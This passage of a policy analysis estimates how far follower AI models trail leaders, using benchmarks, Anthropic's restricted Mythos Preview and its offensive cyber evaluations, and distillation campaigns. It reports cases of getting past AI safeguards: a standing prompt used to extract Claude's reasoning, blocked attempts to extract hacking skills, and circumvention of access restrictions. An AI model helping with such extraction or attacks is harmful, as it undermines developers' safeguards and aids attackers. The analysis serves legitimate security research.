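The study can't prove that this is why the two figures differ, because public and private benchmarks also test different things. All three benchmarks that the researchers class as reasoning are private, so open models could be further behind on private tests partly because they are worse at reasoning.

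### What the choice of test does to the value of secrecy

Under the earlier accounting in months, each measurement of V4 Pro's lag implies a different value for stealing the model it caught up with. A thief who steals a closed model on its release day, needs two months to get it running, and would otherwise have to wait for V4 Pro gains the lag minus two months. That is six and a half months for GPT-5 if CAISI is right, and about a week for Sonnet 4.6 if the Intelligence Index is right. At a constant benefit of 10 units a month, the first theft is worth 65 units and the second 2. The lags differ by a factor of about four, but the values differ by a factor of more than 30 because the same two months are subtracted from each lag.

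The value of stolen weights also depends on what the thief wants them for. Once V4 Pro was free to download, stolen weights of Opus 4.6 would have added nothing for competition mathematics, where V4 Pro scored higher. They would still have been useful for rewriting unfamiliar software, where Opus 4.6 passed 60% of PortBench's hidden checks and V4 Pro passed 44%. Private tests are the better guide for a state that wants a model for problems nobody has published. Given the biases above, six to eight months seems a fair estimate of V4 Pro's lag on such problems, compared with two to four months on familiar ones.

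The lag could be longer on real work than on any of these tests. Developers train their models on tasks that a computer can mark, and these tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks, so even a private test may resemble what a model was trained on. Large closed developers have more business customers to tell them where a model fails, and probably care less about benchmark scores. DeepSeek's results fit this, since V4 Pro looked close to Opus 4.6 on published tests but slightly worse than the older Opus 4.5 on tasks from DeepSeek's engineers. A Chinese programmer whose review ChinaTalk translated tried V4 Pro on four software projects. The model traced bugs to their cause much as the GPT and Opus models do, but it sometimes dropped details in large projects, and its designs were less polished than those of Opus.

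Some evidence points the other way. GLM-5.2 did well on the office exam, and in DeepSeek's blind comparison of V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks, human judges rated V4 Pro as good or better 63% of the time. But DeepSeek chose the tasks, and a Chinese company's model might be expected to do best in Chinese.

Release dates also leave out the time that finished models spend in safety testing. American developers test more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and scaling01 thinks this could add another month to the lag.

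## How long Claude Mythos Preview stayed ahead while access was restricted

Claude Mythos Preview is a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but made available only to organisations it chose, largely because of the model's skill at breaking into computers. No theft of the weights has come to light, so the case can't show what a thief would have done with them, but it is the nearest thing to a direct test of the value of exclusive access. Anthropic and its partners reported what they did with the model, and government evaluators ran the same tests on the models that followed. In a simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after the announcement, did as well as an early version of Mythos Preview. An open-weight model released a little over three months after the announcement also completed the attack. Mythos Preview kept its lead longer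 at turning known software flaws into working attacks.

### From first use to restricted release

Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours checking that an early version would not damage its own systems, then gave staff access on 24 February. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic restricted access for that reason, although its safety policy did not require it to.

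A draft blog post about the model leaked through a misconfigured publishing system before the official announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The announcement on 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, who would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic had first used the model internally six weeks before the announcement, and many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

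On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released a successor in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). In November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Mythos Preview itself was still available only to selected organisations.

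The partners used the model through a service that Anthropic could monitor or withdraw, on terms that allowed only defensive work, and they never held the weights. Someone who stole the weights would not have faced those limits, so the partners' results are better evidence of the value of having the model early than of the value of controlling it.

### What the partners did with the head start

Anthropic said in its first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

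Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers, and its count for high and critical flaws shrinks at every step:

| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
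| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched by 22 May | 75 |

Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Some of the 530 reports were sent before anyone had checked them because the maintainers wanted them.

By convention, whoever finds a software flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the software's owner can fix it and users can update. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to finish AISI's simulated attack, came out 100 days after Mythos Preview was announced. A flaw that a partner reported after 17 April was therefore still within its 90 days when Kimi K3 came out. A three-month head start is worth much less to defenders than it sounds if finding flaws, fixing them and updating the software takes about as long.

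When a head start is counted in months, its value also depends on how much better the model is than the next-best one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence on this. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

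The widely used program curl was a hard test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already good at it. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of how serious a flaw was. Those advantages could still matter in practice, since people's time was the bottleneck. But the figure of 10,000 flaws is a poor measure of what exclusive access was worth, because much of the work of finding them didn't depend on having a model nobody else had.

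### GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI tests models on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model starts inside a small company's network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

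GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. But AISI had meanwhile received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy of the weights saved later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated attack, which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI explains that the partners received this stronger version on 7 April. So GPT-5.5 had caught up with a version that Anthropic had already improved on.

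With only ten attempts, two equally able models would differ by three or more completed runs roughly one time in four, so the results on The Last Ones alone don't prove that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. The two models also performed almost equally on AISI's shorter tasks. On six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, the newer Mythos Preview succeeded every time. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth as well once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process.

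Harder tests of exploit development show a clearer difference. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to make it do something it shouldn't. In June, Epoch AI's version of the ECI for computer security combined about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits. The leading models had improved at a steady pace since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

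Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, so at the usual pace a model this good would have appeared in November. By the same reasoning, a model as good as GPT-5.5 would have appeared in late July, so OpenAI was still about three and a half months of ordinary progress behind. Some observers had called the two models equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with the early version or relied on older tests on which both scored near the maximum.

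GPT-5.5 mattered less to a would-be thief than to Anthropic's competitors. It gave paying customers an ability similar to Mythos Preview's, but OpenAI kept the weights private and put safeguards on the service. Anyone who wanted to attack without being watched still had to steal a model or wait for one with open weights.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. By then, four publicly available closed models had finished the attack, and the best two had done so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

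| Model | Released | Attempts finished, out of 10 | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Not released | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 7 April, to partners only | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Late April | 3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 1 | 17 |

Even this one test gives two lags for Kimi K3. It was 3.3 months behind the announcement of Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the test. Measured by average steps, though, it was level with Opus 4.6, which came out 5.3 months before it. The shorter lag depends on a single run, which may have come down to luck. If Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 both had a one-in-ten chance of finishing each attempt, each would have failed all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 could easily have finished once and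 Kimi K3 not at all.

The second test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It scores how far a model gets towards a full exploit of each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is making the browser run any code the attacker chooses, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

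This gap is much harder to explain by chance. If Kimi K3 could reach the top result on even 7% of such flaws, it would have had only about a one-in-twenty chance of missing that result on all 41. In July, three months after Mythos Preview was announced, an analyst would have had to record that no open model had yet matched it on this skill.

The evaluators called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and its overall computer security score is based only on ExploitBench, while other models' scores include more tasks. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the versions the public could buy would have helped an attacker less. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

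The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real ones. It has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route that works. On such a network, a model that succeeds one time in ten is nearly as useful as one that succeeds six times in ten, because with nine tries it has a 61% chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker who failed eight times would probably have alerted somebody. The reliability lead that Mythos Preview kept is therefore probably worth more against defended networks than the simulation suggests.

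### AISI's study of open models

The lags of 4 and 7 months given earlier for GLM-5.2 come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July before AISI could test Kimi K3. The study also covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. It compared both models with closed ones on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks such as The Last Ones. AISI had previously found longer lags, of 6 to 10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025.

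DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on long attacks, so AISI's summary that open models now trail by 4 to 7 months understates its lag there. On the short tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders at computer security even when it was new. AISI says that its other simulated networks gave broadly similar results.

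AISI lists several weaknesses in the study. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly. It has few simulated attacks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, the result doesn't show whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. AISI also has not published the earlier tests in detail.

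The most important caveat is that a four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 is weak evidence of how long open models would take to match Mythos Preview, and AISI warns against using it as a forecast. GLM-5.2 caught up with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which both came before the jump in ability that AISI saw in April. The figures cover only past lags, and the leaders had since sped up.

Price also affects the value of a lag. Using advertised prices, AISI estimates that one long run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone whose goal allows many attempts may prefer the follower's cheaper model even when the leader's is better.

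### GLM-5.3 and the lag on exploits

The lead in building exploits may have shrunk considerably by the end of the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August. In Anthropic's tests, it developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The article does not identify the version of Mythos. An open model had nearly caught up four to five months after the announcement if it was Mythos Preview, or in less than three months if it was Mythos 5, which was released on 9 June.

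Other evaluators found a wider gap. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a different set. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's October estimate for the same model was six to seven months. Counting back four months from August gives April and Mythos Preview, which implies that GLM-5.3 had caught up with that model. Counting back six or seven months gives only January or February and earlier models, which implies that it had not.

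The length of Anthropic's lead thus depends on the follower, the skill and the starting date:

| Follower | What it matched | Months after first internal use | Months after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Early version on The Last Ones | 2 | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3, weights due 27 July | At least one finished attack | 5 | 3.6 |
| GLM-5.3, August | Nearly the same rate of working exploits, if the comparison was with Mythos Preview | 5 to 6 | 4 to 5 |

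If a thief had copied the model on 24 February, run it immediately and had no other way to get an equally good model, the theft would have put them about two months ahead of a rival with OpenAI's resources and five or six months ahead of someone waiting for an open model. These figures hold only if the early version was already as good as the one AISI tested, which is uncertain. Copying the model on the day it was announced would have shortened either lead by six weeks.

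### Forecasts made in spring and early summer 2026

In April, Anthropic said only that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread. In its June announcement, it said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week of the announcement, suggested a longer lag. It estimated that open models usually reproduce a capability 6 to 18 months after it appears inside a closed laboratory, which would be between August 2026 and August 2027 if counted from Anthropic's first internal use. But its author thought open models might do better in computer security than in general, because much of the skill may come from being very good at programming, for which there is plenty of public training material. He was unsure how much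 expert knowledge Anthropic had added.

He also recalled that similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had mostly proved unfounded, and he argued against calls to restrict open models. He accepted that this case was different because the weaknesses in the world's software were real and already known.

In June the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned jointly that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap sooner than the agencies expected. Axios' examples are not strong evidence of this for hacking. One is GLM-5.2's place on rankings of general ability and web design, but AISI found the model months behind on computer security.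 The Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, switches between other companies' public models. Sakana claims that Fugu Ultra reaches the level of Mythos, but even if it does, it depends on the leading developers keeping those models on sale.

The forecasts that the lead would last months were right, though other developers caught up at the fast end of the forecasts or slightly sooner. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks. An open model completed the simulated attack five months after Mythos Preview's first internal use, while Interconnects had suggested at least six. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on exploits within five or six months, if that result holds up. The trend in Epoch AI's index had pointed to a leading model of this level in November, but an open one may have arrived in August.

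This evidence does not show whether Anthropic's forecast was right, because the company did not define "Mythos-class" or say how many companies count as "many." Several models had qualified by July if the standard is finishing The Last Ones at least once, but Kimi K3 was far from qualifying on ExploitBench. Gordin found the same difficulty in forecasts of the Soviet bomb.

Events since April also don't show how dangerous an early general release of Mythos Preview would have been. GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits and came with safeguards, which weakens an argument Epoch AI mentions, that Mythos Preview could have gone on sale without causing a catastrophe because GPT-5.5 did. Attackers did use the models they could get. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

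### The Olympiad model of 2025

Most unreleased models leave much less public evidence than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced, described in a long document and let outsiders test. In July 2025, OpenAI said that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The company did not plan to release that model for months. In early August it launched GPT-5, a separate model, so anyone who dated OpenAI's mathematical ability from its releases would have missed the stronger model.

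OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, and two days later its closest rival, Google DeepMind, announced that a version of its Gemini model had reached the same score, 35 points out of 42. Both companies must have had their models running before either announcement, so the actual gap between them could have been weeks in either direction.

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model, on 27 November 2025, about four months after OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their results. It reported that the model solved five of the six problems, as theirs had. The comparison is a little generous to DeepSeek, since the problems and their solutions had been public since July. If it is fair, a thief who stole OpenAI's model on the day of the announcement would have gained at most about four months in this kind of mathematics, and a laboratory as strong as Google DeepMind would have gained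 almost nothing by stealing it.

### The hidden frontier

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), by Acharya and Delaney, uses the Olympiad model to argue that the most valuable models to steal are those the public hasn't seen. Companies test and refine leading models internally for months before release. As models get better at programming and research, companies also gain more by keeping them private, because selling access would give competitors the same tool. The best private models could then pull further ahead of the public ones, and some might never be released.

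A rival that steals models only after release stays a few months behind. To catch up, it has to steal the weights while the developer is still using them internally. A stolen model that can do much of the work of AI research also helps the rival build its next model, which adds to the advantage. Acharya and Delaney think developers will spend too little on preventing such theft. Full protection is expensive and slows research, no single company wants to pay for security work that benefits them all, and by the time a theft makes the need obvious, it is too late. They want the American government to require reports on internal models and to share its intelligence about attackers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* had made a similar case earlier in 2025. It added that without such reports, foreign hackers could know more about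 the best American models than American officials do.

Mythos Preview supports the first part of the argument. It existed for at least six weeks before its announcement and was more capable than any public model at the time. Anthropic also used the time before release to let security firms find and patch flaws, as Acharya and Delaney had proposed seven months earlier.

The case fits the rest of the argument less well. Anthropic gave many large companies access within weeks, so it was not withholding the model to outpace competitors. OpenAI must already have been developing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a thief could have stolen nearly the same capability from whichever company guarded its model less well. Anthropic also judged that Mythos Preview did not speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier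 model. If that is right, a thief would have gained some months of superior hacking ability but no lasting lead in building AI.

### Holding back on both sides

The effect of unreleased models on a published lag is simple to write down. If both developers finish a model and then wait before releasing it:

*published lag = true lag + time the follower waits − time the leader waits*

The follower's delay in publishing can affect the apparent lag more than the leader's delay, as it did with GPT-3. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held Gopher back five months longer than OpenAI had held GPT-3, which made the lag between publications 19 months when the true lag was 14.

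In 2026, the leading developer's delay was sometimes longer than the follower's. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, while Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests. If those were the only delays, the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3 would understate Anthropic's lead by a month. Even a one-month correction is rough, because the version Anthropic's staff first used was not the version its partners got. Some methods exclude Mythos Preview, including Raschka's, which counts only closed models that the public can use.

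Followers have recently begun to limit what they release too, especially in computer security. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Nobody outside Moonshot has checked these figures. Tencent reduced hacking abilities in its Hy4 model, and Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to a Chinese government proposal to ban the export of AI tools that can attack important infrastructure.

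Moonshot can therefore build a better model than the public Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a lag based on that model's score overstates how far behind the company is. The weaker public version is still the right comparison for a criminal who can only download models, and stolen weights are now worth more to him because the free alternative is worse. The public lag exaggerates what the Chinese state would gain by stealing an American model, because the state may be able to get the stronger version from a domestic company. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese developers already had very good models in private.

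## How training on American models' outputs shortens the Chinese lag

Most leading models are on sale, and anyone who buys access can use the answers as training data, a practice called distillation. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, because few outsiders could use it. The six Chinese companies that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse of distillation have allegedly been doing it since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The lags of Chinese models since then may therefore reflect both what their developers worked out alone and what they learned from the leading models.

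### What a follower learns by asking

If a rival's model writes out its reasoning along with its answers, a follower that trains its own model on both can teach it how to reach an answer. The follower can also have the rival's model grade its own model's attempts, then train its model to produce more like those that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude both to write out reasoning and to grade.

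In 2015, Google researchers developed a form of distillation in which a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible output. Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it outputs, so the models they train learn less from each answer. Someone who has the weights can see all the probabilities and run as many queries as their chips allow, and the developer cannot cut off their access.

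Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, but nobody can steal a whole model that way, as Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The follower still has to build a good model of its own to train on the leader's outputs, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the finished model.

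The student model also performs worse than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. A student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and account data, and in DeepSeek's case traced accounts to particular researchers. It also says it detected MiniMax's collection while it was still under way, and that MiniMax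 switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The volumes in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), were much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for each company:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
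|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, but without a figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

According to the September report, Alibaba added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would reveal its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

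None of the three companies accused in February had answered the allegations when TechInformed reported them. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its Kimi K3 model's gains came from original changes in architecture, not distillation. Both could have contributed, since a better architecture makes the main training run more efficient and distilled answers mostly help with the refinement that follows.

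Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted, but it published no measurement of how much. It also has a stake in the answer, because it competes with these companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for the chip export controls it already supported. The number of exchanges measures how hard the companies tried, and it includes only the exchanges that Anthropic detected. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba's campaign came to 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September total was five times as large for a period twice as long, so either Alibaba had sped up or Anthropic had got better at detecting its exchanges.

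DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, so the 12.1 million exchanges in July can't have helped it. That leaves the 150,000 that Anthropic had reported in February. If each contained 10,000 tokens, the figure that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses for MiniMax, DeepSeek got 1.5 billion tokens, compared with the about 4 billion it had used to distil R1. On these figures, Claude probably contributed little to V4 Pro, unless DeepSeek collected far more than Anthropic noticed. DeepSeek may also have trained V4 Pro on other models' outputs. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs.

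### Two explanations for the same six months

Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one six months after its release. Its developer might have needed twelve months without the American model's answers, or only seven:

| Role of distillation | Lag while the leader sells access | Lag if the leader also withheld its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 months | 12 months |
| Small | 6 months | 7 months |

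A thief who copies the weights on release day and runs them at once gains six months, whether distillation plays a large or a small role. If the role is large, guarding the weights while selling access protects only half the lead that complete secrecy would have given. If it is small, selling access shortens the lead by only a month, and the weights are worth only six months because the followers were close behind on their own.

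Anyone valuing a model already on sale can therefore use the measured lag without knowing how much distillation contributed. Distillation's contribution matters much more for a model that the developer keeps for its own staff. Outsiders cannot distil that model directly, so a lag measured from models on sale understates the value of its weights, by six months in the first case and one month in the second. The contribution also matters for predicting what will happen if American companies manage to block distillation.

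### What distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes the most serious attempt to estimate how much computation a company saves by training on the outputs of a leader's models, which is called distillation. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the computation could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and distillation. It doubts that the first two help poorer companies much more than richer ones, because rich companies also have good researchers and can also copy. It guesses that distillation reduces the computation needed "several-fold", though probably less than tenfold.

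Epoch AI calls its own evidence patchy:

- When DeepSeek distilled R1 into older Qwen models, the students reached a given score on GPQA Diamond with several times less pre-training computation than ordinary models would have needed. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the saving was a factor of hundreds or more. A method that gives such different savings on two tests has no single "efficiency gain".
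- The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one part of how its developers trained it, so six is an upper limit on its contribution.
- OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, may have several times fewer weights. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do considerably worse on some tests, especially of factual knowledge.

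The first example shows a saving in computation, the second in data and the third in model size, and these savings can't easily be converted into one another. OpenAI also has full access to its own models when it distils them, which a Chinese rival lacks.

A saving in computation still has to become a saving in months. The falling cost of training, which Pilz and colleagues describe, gives a rough way to do this. Suppose the leader spent *k* times what the follower can afford, distillation cuts the follower's cost by a factor of *s*, and the cost of an equal model falls by a factor of *r* a year anyway:

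*months the follower waits = 12 × ln(k ÷ s) ÷ ln(r)*

With a tenfold gap in spending and the low and high rates of falling cost used earlier for GPT-3, the waits are:

| Saving from distillation | Wait if costs fall 3.9-fold a year | Wait if costs fall 26-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 months | 8.5 months |
| 3-fold | 10.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 5-fold | 6.1 months | 2.6 months |

A fivefold saving therefore shortens the lag by about 14 months at the low rate and 6 at the high one. We can't determine from the lag which rate is right. A lag of six to eight months, the range suggested earlier for V4 Pro on unfamiliar problems, is consistent with a four- to fivefold saving if costs fall slowly and less than a twofold saving if they fall fast. The high rate may already include some of the effect of distillation.

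scaling01 tried to find the effect in the pace of progress. Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index since some time between August and October 2025, so the analyst suggests that large-scale distillation may have begun then. The analyst doesn't think much of this estimate, and rightly so. Catching up may be easier than leading, Chinese developers may have trained for that index, and the comparison picks out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies. Nor does the ECI show the same change, since the best open models, which were Chinese, improved more slowly on it than closed ones between July 2025 and April 2026.

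Another method is to look for frequently used words and phrases that one model may have picked up from another. By this measure, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Such traces may show which models a developer used, but not how much it gained from them. Epoch AI also mentions suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### How much Chinese developers do on their own

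The boldest claims about distillation are based on China's shortage of chips. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, the computer scientist Elbaum (2026) notes that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's most powerful AI computing and China 15%. He concludes that distillation is "highly likely" to explain a significant part of China's catching up, because other factors could not make up for so few chips, but he concedes that measuring its share would be complex. His argument shows that something must be saving Chinese developers computation, but the usual fall in training costs could account for much of that saving, as the table above suggests.

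Toner is more cautious. She thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely, and she calls their scientists "genuinely innovative". Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* takes a middle view, that Chinese developers train strong models themselves and use distillation to close the last, expensive part of the gap with the leaders. The investment firm wants American developers to sell the right to train on their outputs, so it has reason to stress how useful those outputs are. It also reports that the American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

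Followers have caught up by copying ideas without copying outputs, as several did with GPT-3. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes. Seven months after it appeared, a small team of academics who knew only the outline of its design had a model that scored 80% where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI also notes that distillation can't easily account for all of a model's reasoning ability. Developers usually have to train the model on many problems, using its own mistakes to improve it, so a follower must still set up those problems and pay for the training.

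According to Anthropic's September report, Z.ai tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, found its defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later came close to Mythos at building exploits in Anthropic's own tests. If the report and the test results are both right, Z.ai got close to Anthropic's best hacking ability without learning it directly from Anthropic's best model. But Z.ai could have learned a lot about programming from Opus 4.6, and Anthropic can't see what Z.ai asked other companies' models.

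Progress that doesn't come from distillation may still depend on American work. Toner lists several thefts of methods and data. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company designs its technology. In January 2026, an American court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing information from Google, much of it about AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. Toner doesn't say that any of this reached a Chinese AI developer, but we can't tell from the lag alone whether a developer used a stolen method or rediscovered it.

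Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers some months, on this evidence. A more precise figure would depend on assumptions that nobody has tested.

### Two restrictions in one autumn

In autumn 2026, it became harder for Chinese developers to distil American models and to use advanced American chips. American developers improved their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described new defences in October, and that DeepSeek has faced an obstacle because developers hide their models' reasoning. On 19 November, a US rule took effect that limits Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule applies above roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay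 flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Reuters reported the first signs of delay on 26 November, citing unnamed sources, in a story that The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. One source said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it was late, and that the chip rule could now push it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing. The safeguards had slowed Moonshot too, but it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The difficulty of getting American outputs therefore depends on the least protected good model.

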